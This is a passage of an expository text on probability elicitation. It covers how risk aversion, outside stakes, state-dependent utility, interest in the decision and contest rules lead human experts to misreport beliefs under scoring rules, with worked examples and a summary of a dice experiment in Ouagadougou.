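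She can at least direct the expert's effort to the question she cares about. In a passage Sono quotes, Savage considers someone forecasting whether a game will end in a win, a loss or a tie. If little money changes hands after a tie, the forecaster has little reason to think about how likely a tie is, and can concentrate on the relative chances of winning and losing. That suits a questioner who mainly wants to know who is stronger. Savage suggests offering two visibly separate contracts, a small one on whether there will be a tie and a larger one on who wins if there isn't. The two contracts are mathematically equivalent to a single scoring rule, but he thought separating them might work better psychologically.

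Savage also thought that the questioner would not have to pay more for using a scoring rule, as long as the expert's utility is roughly linear. The expert wants an acceptable average wage, and the questioner can reach any average by adding a constant to the rule. An expert whose payments vary widely might in principle demand a higher average, but Savage thought the more important reason to limit the variation was that it would distort the report.

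The conflict between effort and risk is worst for very unlikely events. Suppose an investor wants to know whether the chance of a disaster is one in a million or two in a million. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who believes one in a million and reports two in a million loses a trillionth of the top payment on average. The top payment would have to be a trillion dollars for that mistake to cost $1. The logarithmic rule is far more sensitive to small probabilities, but b would still have to be about $3.3 million. A truthful expert would then receive about $45 million less if the disaster happened than if it didn't. No ordinary expert's utility is close to straight over that range, and few could pay such a debt.

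Savage called the difficulties here "insuperable" but considered one way around them. Nobody could usefully bet with him on whether the recently married Smiths' first birth would be quadruplets, but a questioner could elicit how many sets of quadruplets he expected in the next million American births, which he put at about two. He didn't think this helped much, because a real expert on multiple births would want to take into account that Mrs Smith was a twin and very young, and there would never be a large number of sufficiently similar births.

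### What caution over small sums implies

If utility is a smooth function of total wealth, ordinary payments should cause almost no shading. An expert with $50,000, logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.75 would report 0.7498 under a quadratic rule with a top payment of $100. Yet Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people showed significant risk aversion even over small gambles.

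In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin argued that the falling value of extra wealth can't plausibly explain this caution. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If they maximise expected utility, the last $100 they own must be worth more to them than the next $110. Because marginal utility is higher at lower wealth, the last $110 they own must be worth at least a tenth more than the last $100, and so more than 1.1 times as much as the next $110.

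The same reasoning applies at every level of wealth, so each block of $110 is worth at most 1/1.1 times the block below it. The value of all possible winnings is therefore less than

1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + ... = 11 units.

Losses grow in the other direction. Losing eight blocks, or $880, costs more than

1.1 + 1.1² + ... + 1.1⁸ ≈ 12.6 units.

This person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $880 or winning any sum, including a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would do that. *Rabin's Paradox*, an online essay explaining the argument, cites an experiment in which about 90 per cent of undergraduates refused a smaller version of the first bet, with about $10 at stake.

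Some utility functions common in work on scoring rules fail the same test. If exponential utility with θ = 0.01 per dollar described all of an expert's financial decisions, the expert would refuse an even chance of losing $70 or winning any amount, however large. With θ = 0.03, they would refuse to risk even $24. These functions can describe how someone responds to a table of modest payments, but not how the same person would choose between jobs or buy a house.

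Rabin's argument doesn't need the person to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. That requirement is open to objection, since under Bernoulli's logarithmic formula, for example, someone refuses the bet only if they have less than $1,100. Suppose instead that someone would refuse it at any wealth from $1,000 below their present level to $5,000 above it, and might accept it elsewhere. The same calculation, applied only within that range, shows that they would refuse an even chance of losing $1,100 or winning $50,000. This is less extreme than refusing a billion dollars, but it's still hard to believe of someone who isn't in financial trouble.

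Readers of the essay raised more practical objections. Losing $100 might hurt a student with $300 left for the month much more than gaining $110 would help. Someone offered a favourable bet by a stranger might also suspect a trick, or decide that an average gain of $5 isn't worth the bother. These are sensible reasons to refuse, and they don't imply anything absurd about large bets, because a huge prize would easily outweigh them. But they rely on something besides a smooth utility curve over total wealth, so anyone who gives them largely accepts Rabin's point.

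A more theoretical reply is that expected utility doesn't have to be defined over total wealth. The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem assigns numbers to outcomes without specifying what an outcome is. If outcomes are gains and losses, someone can be cautious over $100 today without having a lifetime utility function that flattens out almost immediately. But then the same final wealth can have different values depending on where the person started. Critics regard this dependence on the starting point as giving up the traditional theory. The disagreement is partly about what to call the theory, but both sides can accept that caution over small payments is weak evidence about utility over total wealth.

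This makes Savage's remedy less useful to the investor. Shrinking the payments makes a smooth utility curve nearly straight over their range, but it doesn't remove a kink. Suppose an expert compares each payment with the 75 that the quadratic rule pays for certain on a report of one half, and counts anything below 75 as a loss that matters twice as much as an equal gain. With a belief of 0.75, this expert reports as if the odds were 1.5 instead of 3, which gives a report of 0.60. With any belief between one third and two thirds, they report exactly one half. If the investor divides all the payments by 100, the certain payment becomes 0.75, the expert judges gains and losses against that instead, and every report stays the same.

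Measuring an expert's caution at one scale and using it at another also becomes risky. If an investor estimated θ from the analyst's answers to some ten-dollar gambles, then used the estimate to interpret a report backed by a $50,000 bonus, the investor would be relying on the extrapolation that Rabin attacked.

### When more money makes the expert worse off

So far, we have assumed that an extra dollar is always worth at least a little to the expert. A large enough payment might break that assumption. If an analyst in a dangerous city wins a million dollars and the news gets out, the money may attract thieves, kidnappers or people with doubtful legal claims, so beyond some amount the analyst might prefer to receive less. The following invented example shows how this preference affects what an expert reports.

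Let the investor pay 1 - (q - x)² in millions of dollars, so the top payment is a million, and let the expert's utility be

u(z) = z - z²/1.6,

with z also in millions. Marginal utility is 1 - 1.25z, which reaches zero at $800,000 and is negative above it. Suppose the expert believes that success has probability 0.9. A truthful report would pay $990,000 after a success and $190,000 after a failure. The best report solves

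0.9(1 - q)[1 - 1.25S1(q)] = 0.1q[1 - 1.25S0(q)],

which gives q ≈ 0.54. At that report, the investor pays about $788,000 after a success and $708,000 after a failure. The expert gives up about $130,000 in average payment, and gets to keep the sum close to the amount they most want in either case.

The analyst with square-root utility, an ordinary risk-averse expert, reports about 0.834 for the same belief. Lowering the report always leaves this analyst worse off if the project succeeds. The endangered expert is better off lowering the report from 0.9 to 0.553 whether the project succeeds or fails. The change reduces the success payment from $990,000 to the ideal $800,000 and raises the failure payment from $190,000 to about $694,000.

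Even when certain of success, this expert therefore reports only 0.553, the highest report any belief can produce. An ordinary risk-averse expert who is certain of success reports 1. A belief of 0.6 produces a report of 0.509, and a belief of 0.75 produces 0.523. By symmetry, an expert certain of failure reports 0.447. All possible beliefs therefore produce reports within a range of about eleven percentage points, and rounding to the nearest ten per cent would hide almost everything the expert knows.

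The best report would still be 0.54 if the expert could quietly give away everything above $800,000, which would make the extra money useless instead of harmful. Both payments at that report are already below $800,000, where the expert's utility is the same in the two cases. The best report is 0.54 because extra money after a success is worth almost nothing.

Whether excess money is harmful or merely useless matters when the excess begins at a smaller payment. Suppose utility peaks at $300,000, with u(z) = z - z²/0.6. The safe report of one half pays $750,000, which is now far too much. An expert who believes success has probability 0.9 does best to report about 0.17. This report pays about $315,000 after a success, and the expert accepts a one in ten chance of receiving $970,000 after a failure. If they could give the excess away, any report between about 0.16 and 0.84 would serve them equally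 well. The theorem that a risk-averse expert reports between one half and their belief doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that more money is always better.

The investor can solve this by keeping the payments below the dangerous amount, but capping the payments of a proper rule makes it improper. Suppose that, in the first example, she keeps the original rule but refuses to pay more than $800,000. Even a risk-neutral expert with a belief of 0.9 would then report 0.553, because a higher report would add nothing after a success and lose money after a failure.

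She should shrink every payment in the same proportion instead. If the top payment is $800,000, the rule remains proper and the expert never receives more than they want. Marginal utility becomes (1 - q)² after a success and q² after a failure, so the condition for the best report simplifies to

q/(1 - q) = [p/(1 - p)]^(1/3).

The expert reports the cube root of the odds they believe. A belief of 0.9 means odds of 9, whose cube root is about 2.08, so the expert reports 0.675. The investor has removed the danger, but the expert still has ordinary risk aversion over the remaining payments. The expert reports about 0.843 when the top payment is $400,000 and about 0.892 when it is $80,000.

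## When the expert gains or loses from the event itself

So far, only the expert's payment from the score has depended on the event. But people who know enough to make a useful forecast often stand to gain or lose money from the event in other ways. An analyst may own shares in the company whose project they are assessing, and a farmer who forecasts a flood may have crops in the field. Kadane and Winkler ruled out such cases in 1988 with what they called the no-stake condition, which requires that the expert's wealth, apart from the score, be the same whether or not the event occurs.

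### A bonus that depends on the event

Let Δ be the stake, the amount by which the event raises the expert's wealth. The condition for the best report then becomes

q/(1 - q) = [p/(1 - p)] × [u′(S1(q) + Δ)/u′(S0(q))].

Suppose an analyst with square-root utility believes a project has an even chance of success, and the investor uses the quadratic rule with a top payment of 100. Without a stake, the analyst would report 0.5 and receive 75 whatever happened. Now suppose that their employer has promised them a bonus of 100 if the project succeeds. The best report solves

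q/(1 - q) = √(S0(q)/(S1(q) + 100)),

which gives √2 - 1, or about 0.41.

A report of 0.5 would leave the analyst with 175 after a success and 75 after a failure. Reporting 0.41 changes these amounts to about 166 and 83. The analyst gives up 9 after a success, when they are comfortable, and gains 8 after a failure, when they are short of money. This costs them about 0.7 on average and insures them against losing the bonus. If they instead stood to lose 100 from a success, they would report about 0.59 to insure against that loss.

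A stake doesn't always make the report less accurate. The engineer with square-root utility, who thinks a component has a 10 per cent chance of failing, reports about 17 per cent when nothing else is at stake. If a failure would also bring the engineer 100 in repair work, they report about 9 per cent. This bonus lowers the report by nearly as much as risk aversion raises it towards one half. Such a bonus has the same effect as the extra payment for rain in the earlier example. Under this quadratic rule, a bonus of 50 leads an expert who believes the probability is one quarter to report exactly that, and a bonus above 100 leads every risk-averse expert who is uncertain to report too low a probability.

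A stake paid in money doesn't affect a risk-neutral expert. Their average total is

p[S1(q) + Δ] + (1 - p)S0(q) = [p·S1(q) + (1 - p)S0(q)] + pΔ.

The last term doesn't contain q, so the truthful report is still best. This holds only if the report can't change p or Δ. An expert whose forecast could cause the event, or persuade someone to make a decision the expert cares about, has a reason to misreport even if their utility is linear.

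*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes (which pay a fixed sum if the event occurs) as ways of eliciting a probability. All three reveal the expert's belief if utility is linear in money, and all three can fail if the expert has both a curved utility and a stake in the event.

Making the payments small isn't enough to remove the influence of utility either. De Finetti's hypothesis of rigidity treats utility as linear over small payments, but Kadane and Winkler (1987) argue in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* that the expert's other wealth must also be independent of the event.

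In some cases, smaller payments make the distortion worse. Suppose an expert with logarithmic utility thinks an event has an even chance of occurring, and will have $2,000 if it occurs and $1,000 if it doesn't. With a top payment of $10,000, they report about 0.48. With $1,000 they report 0.41, with $100 they report 0.35, and the report approaches one third as the payment approaches zero. A small payment barely narrows the $1,000 gap, so an extra dollar is still worth about twice as much to the expert if the event doesn't occur. They therefore lower their report to earn more in that case, until the reported odds are about half the odds they believe.

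### When the expert can also bet

The bonus was fixed in advance, but an expert can often choose how large a stake to take in the event. An analyst who has reported on a company can buy or sell its shares, and a farmer can choose how much flood insurance to buy. Armantier and Treich model this as a bet that returns a profit of k per unit staked if the event occurs and loses the stake if it doesn't.

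Write X1 and X0 for the expert's total money in the two outcomes. If the expert bets some of the available money but not all of it, the best bet and the best report satisfy

p·k·u′(X1) = (1 - p)·u′(X0)

and

p(1 - q)·u′(X1) = (1 - p)q·u′(X0).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both the belief and the utility function, leaving

q = 1/(1 + k).

The report now depends only on the odds of the bet. The expert can move money between the two outcomes by changing the report or by betting. Raising the report q slightly gains (1 - q)/q units if the event happens for each unit lost if it doesn't, while the bet gains k units for each unit lost. If one offers a better rate, the expert uses more of it and less of the other until the rates are equal.

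Suppose the analyst with square-root utility has 100 in cash and can bet any part of it on the project at even odds. If they believe success has probability 0.6, they bet about 67 and report 0.5. Without the bet, they would report about 0.59. For any belief between 0.5 and about 0.66, they report exactly 0.5 and bet more the more confident they are. Above 0.66 they bet all 100, which has the same effect as a fixed stake of 200. With a belief of 0.75, for example, they report 0.59.

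The scoring rule also affects the bet. At three-to-one odds, the same bet would break even on average at a probability of 0.25. Yet the analyst would start betting at a belief of about 0.22, where each unit staked loses about 0.11 on average. A low report pays more if the project fails, so a small bet on success narrows the gap between the analyst's total payoffs from success and failure.

Kadane and colleagues obtain particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium. An investor who sees only the report can't tell whether an expert with an outside bet is stating a belief or repeating the odds.

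### The dice experiment in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in June 2009 in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. They chose the city partly because the exchange rate let them offer large incentives. Their 301 subjects were current or former university students, mostly men, with a median age of 25. Just over half said they had taken a university course in probability or statistics.

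Each subject considered 30 events based on rolls of two ten-sided dice. The events came in three series of ten, and each series used the same true probabilities: 3, 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 61, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. In the simple series, the dice formed a number between 1 and 100, and the event was that this number fell in a given range. In the complex series, subjects had to work out the chance that the sum of the dice fell in a given range. In the compound series, a coin toss decided which of two ranges would count.

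For each event, subjects picked one of 149 rows in a printed table. Each row listed the payment if the event occurred and the payment if it didn't. The instructions for choosing a row didn't ask for a belief or a probability. The payments came from a quadratic rule with a top payment of 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Row 30, for example, paid 1,440 francs if the event occurred and 3,840 if it didn't, which corresponds to a report of 0.20. Row 75 paid 3,000 francs either way. At the end, the experimenters drew one event at random, rolled the dice once, and paid everyone according to the row they had picked for that event.

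The control group faced only this table. Six other groups each faced one change:

- High pay multiplied every payment by ten. The top payment was slightly more than a month's average starting salary for a graduate.
- Hypothetical pay showed the same large payments, but subjects knew they would receive a flat 3,000 francs.
- Low stake added a bonus of 2,000 francs if the event occurred.
- High stake added a bonus of 8,000 francs if the event occurred.
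- Low hedging gave subjects 2,000 francs, any part of which they could bet on the event. A winning bet returned twice the amount staked.
- High hedging was the same, except that a winning bet returned four times the amount staked.

Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to the reports in each group. One parameter is the probability at which the curve crosses the line of truthful reports, and the other is the curve's slope at that point. Truthful reporting would give a slope of 1, and a lower slope means reports respond less to the true probability. The table gives their estimates for the simple series. The last column, calculated from those estimates, shows the curve's value at a true probability of 0.90.

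| Group | Subjects | Crossing point | Slope | Report for a true 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 43 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| High pay | 43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Hypothetical pay | 48 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Low stake | 41 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| High stake | 44 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Low hedging | 41 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| High hedging | 41 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The control group behaved as risk-averse experts should, overstating low probabilities and understating high ones. Their reports matched their beliefs near one half. The much flatter curve under high pay also fits expected utility, but only with the rising relative risk aversion mentioned earlier, not the constant kind economists commonly assume.

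The stakes moved reports in the predicted direction, at least for likely events. This shift is better evidence for curved utility than the control group's results are. A subject with straight-line utility who treated a 90 per cent chance as smaller than it is would also understate it in the control group, but the bonus would give them no reason to report an even lower chance.

The theory's predictions were poor for unlikely events. It predicted that the curve would cross the truthful line at 0.25 with the low stake and lie below it everywhere with the high stake, but the curves crossed at 0.43 and 0.39 respectively. With the high stake, an expert with square-root utility would report about 0.77 for a true probability of 0.90, which is close to what subjects reported. For a true probability of 0.05, that expert would report about 0.035, but the fitted curve gives about 0.18. Subjects seem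 to have used the score as insurance when they expected the bonus and largely ignored the bonus otherwise.

The hedging results were also mixed. Subjects bet more when the odds were better, and those who could bet gave lower reports for likely events than the control group did. With the doubling bet, the curve crossed near 0.5, as predicted. With the quadrupling bet, it crossed at 0.40 instead of 0.25. The curves were flatter than in the control group but lacked the completely flat stretch that the theory predicts. On average, subjects bet something even on very unlikely events and held some money back even on very likely ones.

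Subjects with hypothetical pay gave the least biased reports but also the noisiest. In the simple series, they put neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the control group. Expected utility makes no prediction for the hypothetical-pay group, because their choices didn't affect their pay.

The differences between the three series conflict most clearly with expected utility. Only the probability of the event should matter, so the curves should have been identical, but in the control group the slope was 0.74 for simple events, 0.56 for compound ones and 0.49 for complex ones. Armantier and Treich suggest that subjects treated the harder probabilities as if they were unknown, and disliked that uncertainty in itself. They point out that random errors in calculating the probabilities wouldn't explain the pattern if the errors averaged zero.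 But people who find a calculation difficult may guess towards the middle, and then their beliefs would differ between the series. The experiment didn't measure those beliefs separately, so it can't rule this out.

Armantier and Treich paid subjects more than most laboratories do, so ordinary experiments may produce smaller distortions. Outside the laboratory, they expect an expert's stake in the event to be much larger than the reward for the forecast, and usually hidden from whoever requests the forecast. Experimenters have more control. If subjects play a game and also predict another player's move, the experimenter can pay them for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random. The experimenter can also have each subject play against one partner and predict the move of another. Both methods stop subjects from using the prediction to insure against a bad result in the game, although Armantier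 and Treich considered the methods' practical value mostly unproven.

### When money is worth more in one outcome

The event can also change what money is worth to the expert without changing how much they have. Suppose an insurer asks a risk-neutral doctor how likely the doctor is to become seriously ill next year, and pays by the quadratic rule. The doctor believes the chance is 0.2, but a dollar would be worth only half as much to them if they were ill. They should halve the odds, from 0.25 to 0.125, and report about 0.11. A cash stake wouldn't have affected the report, because the doctor is risk-neutral.

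Economists call this state-dependent utility. The expert has one utility function, u1, for money if the event occurs and another, u0, for money if it doesn't. For payments z1 and z0, the expert's expected utility is

p·u1(z1) + (1 - p)·u0(z0).

For any other probability r strictly between 0 and 1, an expert with belief r and utility functions (p/r)u1 and ((1 - p)/(1 - r))u0 gets the same expected utility from every pair of payments as an expert with belief p and utility functions u1 and u0, and so always makes the same choices. The doctor with belief 0.2 is therefore indistinguishable from a doctor who believes the chance is 0.11 and values money equally in sickness and health. A different scoring rule wouldn't help, because every scoring rule is a menu of payments and both doctors would choose the same item from any menu.

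Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, applies this point to the tradition of defining probability through choice, from Ramsey and de Finetti to Savage. These definitions rely on a tacit convention that utility doesn't depend on the event, and Karni argues that the axioms don't imply it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* adds that choices can show whether some belief, combined with a state-independent utility, would explain them, but not whether the person holds that belief.

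Hidden stakes create a similar problem even if the investor knows the expert's utility function. According to Armantier and Treich, Karni and Safra (1995), in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*, prove that no method based on marginal rates of substitution can give unbiased beliefs when the experimenter can't observe the expert's stakes. A marginal rate of substitution here is the rate at which the expert would exchange a little money in one outcome for a little in the other. That rate is

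p·u′(w1)/[(1 - p)·u′(w0)],

where w1 and w0 are the expert's wealth in the two outcomes. The experimenter can observe the rate, but if w1 and w0 are hidden, different beliefs can produce it. The result holds even if the experimenter knows u and can run several experiments.

If the expert has exponential utility, more experiments may not help. A stake of Δ multiplies the utility of every payment made if the event occurs by e^(-θΔ). With θ = 0.01 and a stake of 100, an expert whose belief is 0.5 makes the same choices as an expert with no stake whose belief is about 0.27. This holds for payments of any size, so no series of bets on the event could distinguish the two experts.

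Solving this problem requires stronger assumptions or more data. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, offer one procedure that first infers the person's stake from their choices, and another that assumes utility has upper and lower limits. With those limits, the difference between an enormous gain and an enormous loss is worth nearly the same whatever the person started with, so the stake hardly matters. The second procedure therefore doesn't cover exponential utility, which has no lower limit. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, gives a design for people who value money differently in different outcomes. *Identification of misreported beliefs* objects that the methods based on bounded utility approach the true belief only as the payments grow without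 limit, so the experimenter must either pay very large sums or use hypothetical payments.

Its own proposal is less ambitious. Suppose a Democratic voter in the United States forecasts whether the party's candidate will win, and the score determines the voter's chance of winning a fixed prize. The voter might enjoy the prize more if their candidate wins, which would lead them to report too high a probability. The experimenter then offers the voter a choice between two coin tosses. In one, the voter gets both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. In the other, the voter gets only one of the two, depending on the toss.

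Let v1 be what the prize is worth to the voter if the candidate wins, and v0 what it is worth if the candidate loses. If the donation raises the voter's probability of a win from p to p′, the advantage of the first coin toss is

½(p′ - p)(v1 - v0).

The donation is equally likely in both tosses, so the pleasure of helping the campaign doesn't affect the choice between them. A voter who picks the first toss must therefore value the prize more after a win, and so has overstated the probability, while a voter who picks the second has understated it. The experimenter learns the direction of the error but not its size, and doesn't need to know how much the donation helps.

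### When the expert cares about the decision

An expert who cares about what the principal will do with the forecast has a more direct reason to misreport. Suppose an investor will fund a project if a risk-neutral analyst reports a probability of success of at least 0.70, and the analyst will get consulting work worth 20 if the project is funded. Under the quadratic rule, an analyst who believes the probability is 0.60 loses only 1 on average by reporting 0.70, and gains 20. An analyst with any belief between about 0.25 and 0.70 will do the same. Since the investor earns 30 from a success and loses 70 from a failure, she would lose 44 on average by funding a project with a 26 per cent chance of success.

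Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, works out which payments remove this incentive. Let d(q) be the decision that follows from report q, and let b(d, x) be what decision d is worth to the expert if the outcome is x. The principal should pay

C(q, x) = S(q, x) - b(d(q), x),

where S is any proper scoring rule. Boutilier calls C a compensation rule, and proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. The expert receives C from the principal and b from the decision, which add up to an ordinary proper score. In the example, the investor pays the quadratic score but deducts 20 if she funds the project.

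The expert might refuse these terms. If the top payment were only 20, an analyst with a belief of 0.75 would average 16.25 before the deduction, and so would pay the investor 3.75 on average. If the analyst expected the investor to fund the project anyway, they would do better to stay silent. Adding a flat 5 to every payment prevents this average loss, because the analyst's average payment before the deduction is then at least 20 whatever they believe.

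The cheapest rule that always makes taking part worthwhile pays the expert the difference between what their favourite decision would have been worth to them and what the actual decision is worth to them. Here the investor would pay 20 if she turned the project down and nothing if she funded it. The analyst would end up with 20 either way, so they would have no reason to lie, but also no financial reason to tell the truth or do any research. This rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

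To set the deduction, the principal has to know what each decision is worth to the expert in each outcome, in the same units as the payment. The model adds the payment to the expert's other interests, so it doesn't correct for risk aversion. The expert doesn't need to know the principal's decision rule in advance. The principal can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct the value to the expert of whatever she decides, as long as the expert can later check what she did. Keeping the decision rule secret without making the deduction would weaken the incentive to misreport, but wouldn't remove it.

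Boutilier also considers a principal who knows each of these values only to within a range of width δ. If she always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, the expert can gain at most δ by misreporting. Suppose the investor knows that the consulting work is worth between 18 and 22, and deducts 20. If it is really worth 22, the analyst still gains 2 if the project is funded, and will report 0.70 whenever their belief is between about 0.56 and 0.70. The investor could then fund a project that loses her 14 on average. Multiplying the scores by ten would raise the lowest belief at which the analyst misreports to about 0.655 and cut the largest average loss to 4.5.

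A misreport harms the principal only if it changes her decision, so Boutilier recommends a scoring rule that penalises errors most heavily near the probabilities where her decision would change. Even then, compensating the expert can cost more than the forecast is worth if the expert cares about the decision as much as the principal does. Boutilier suggests choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are already close to the principal's.

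## Contests, reputation and prediction markets

Payments based on scoring rules are rare outside laboratories, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Organisers more often rank forecasters and reward only those at the top. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted its users' film ratings, and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2 per cent the title of "superforecaster". A score then matters to a forecaster only for the reward it brings, and that reward can jump at a threshold.

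### When only first place pays

Suppose the investor asks two analysts about the same project, gives a single prize to the one with the higher quadratic score, and settles ties with a coin toss. Both believe that success has probability 0.7, and one knows that the other will report 0.7. If this analyst also reports 0.7, the two always tie, and the analyst wins half the time. Any higher report beats the rival's whenever the project succeeds, so it wins with probability 0.7. A report of 0.71 does as well as a report of 1, because the prize doesn't depend on the margin of victory.

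A risk-averse expert gives up some money in the likely outcome to have more in the unlikely one, where money is worth more to them. That exchange is useless in the contest. A report of one half scores 75 whether the project succeeds or fails, but the rival scores 91 after a success, so the cautious analyst wins only if the project fails. An analyst who would lose after a failure anyway gains nothing by losing narrowly, so they can accept any score in that outcome, however low, in return for a slightly higher score in the outcome they expect.

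The rival can reason the same way. Each wants to report a slightly higher probability than the other, until both report 1. Reporting less would then cut either analyst's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3. The investor hears two analysts express certainty, although both think there is a 30 per cent chance of failure.

Forecasters usually don't know what their rivals will report, and they may care about their own score as well as about winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model this mixture in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, and show that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. To see the trade-off, suppose a risk-neutral analyst with a belief of 0.75 receives the quadratic score in dollars, plus a bonus of B dollars for beating a rival. The analyst thinks the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between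 0.5 and 1, whether or not the project succeeds. Each percentage point added to the analyst's report then adds one percentage point to their chance of winning. The derivative of their average pay is

200(0.75 - q) + B,

so the best report is 0.75 + B/200, up to a limit of 1. A bonus of $10 raises the report to 0.80, and a bonus of $20 raises it to 0.85.

Exaggeration of this kind can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who understands the incentives can revise the reports to get well-calibrated probabilities. This gets harder as the prize grows. With a bonus of $50, every analyst whose belief is 0.75 or more reports 1, so the investor can't tell a belief of 0.75 from one of 0.95.

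Some contestants work out such strategies explicitly. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science competition platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled the games, then his competitors' likely submissions, and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

### Contests over many events

Contests with more questions should reward honesty more, because luck averages out, and simulations by Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems with Current Forecasting Platforms*, partly support this. In a simulated five-question tournament with 30 others, a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind every answer reached the top three about 13.5 per cent of the time by reporting honestly, and 17.3 per cent of the time by distorting two of the five forecasts. With about ten questions, distorting any one forecast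 helped much less. But in another simulation, of a contest with ten yes-or-no questions, honest and highly skilled forecasters still reached the top five less often than equally skilled ones who moved their least certain forecast at random to 0 or 1.

More questions don't always make reports more truthful, and contests can also reward forecasters for reporting less extreme probabilities than they believe. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead can improve their chance of winning this way.

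Suppose a strong forecaster knows that, in each of ten independent events, one outcome has probability 0.9. Their only rival knows nothing and always reports 0.5, scoring 75 per event. If the strong forecaster reports r for each likely outcome, they win when the share of events in which it occurs is above (r + 0.5)/2. If they honestly report 0.9, they need more than seven of the ten likely outcomes to occur, but if they report 0.7, they need only more than six. Counting a tie as half a win, reporting 0.7 raises their chance of winning from about 96 per cent to over 99 per cent. It lowers their average score from 91 to 87, which is still well above the rival's 75.

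Monroe and colleagues prove for a similar contest that even approximate honesty can't be an equilibrium, however many events there are. If everyone were roughly honest, the informed forecaster would do better by moving halfway towards the others' reports of 0.5. Adding events therefore doesn't always make honesty optimal, but the gain from misreporting may be too small to matter. With 100 events in the example above, the honest forecaster would lose less than once in a million contests. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be approximately truthful if each is unsure enough about how good the other is and how the events will turn out.

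Reputation can also have either effect. Suppose an investor will renew an analyst's contract only if the analyst's quadratic score on the current project reaches a certain level, and the analyst cares only about the renewal. The analyst believes the project has a 0.75 probability of success.

| Score needed | Reports with the best chance of renewal | Chance of renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 100% |
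| 80 | 0.56 or higher | 75% |
| 95 | 0.78 or higher | 75% |

If a client requires a score of 60, the analyst should be cautious, because a truthful report would lose the contract after a failure. If the client requires 95, a truthful report would always lose the contract, since it scores only 93.75 even after a success. An analyst with the same belief in both cases might therefore look timid to the first client and reckless to the second.

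### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make the truthful report strictly best for every belief. Their remedy is to draw the winner by lottery. Take any strictly proper rule with scores between 0 and 1, and let Ri be the score of forecaster i. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)[Ri - average score of the other forecasters].

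These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects only Ri, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their expected score. In the contest between two analysts who both believe 0.7, if one reports 0.7, the other now wins half the time by reporting 0.7 too. Reporting 0.9 cuts that chance to 0.48, and reporting 1 cuts it to 0.455. A lottery that divided each score by the total of all the scores wouldn't make truthful reporting the best strategy, because the total can depend on the outcome, which biases reports towards less likely outcomes.

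The scoring rule must be bounded, which excludes the logarithmic rule, and the forecaster must care only about winning the prize. The forecaster doesn't have to be risk neutral, because anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it. It also doesn't matter what the forecaster expects the others to report, or whether the forecaster thinks they know more.

This lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. With n entrants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 100 entrants, someone who was always right while everyone else was always wrong would win at most 2 per cent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer another version for contests with many events, in which the organiser holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent,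 the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows. This version guarantees honest reports only if forecasters also believe that the outcome and reports for one event carry no information about the others, a condition that would fail for questions about the same election in neighbouring states.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that the number of events needed to find a nearly best forecaster can grow roughly in line with the number of entrants. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *WOMAC* that if everyone reported truthfully, an ordinary contest would need far fewer events, and the number would grow only with the logarithm of the number of entrants.

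Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either this lottery or a later randomised design, and think one reason is that organisers don't want chance to pick the winner. They propose scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted by how well those predictions fitted the outcomes, so that an unlucky outcome hurts a good forecaster less. On real forecasting data, their scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. Their case that the method encourages honesty is less complete. They prove that truthful reporting can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasters against the true probabilities, but nobody observes those. Their method uses an estimate instead, which makes it too complex for them to analyse its incentives directly.

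Even in a lottery, forecasters may care about more than the prize. If the organiser publishes the scores, the reputation gained from coming top may be worth more than the prize, and Sempere and Lawsen point out that the incentive to exaggerate then returns. Forecasters who enter several contests can also advertise only their best result. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though the organiser might then have to offer more money. Lichtendahl and Winkler try to reduce the rivalry with joint scoring rules, under which forecasters share business, and show that these rules are strictly proper.

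### Scores on forecasting platforms

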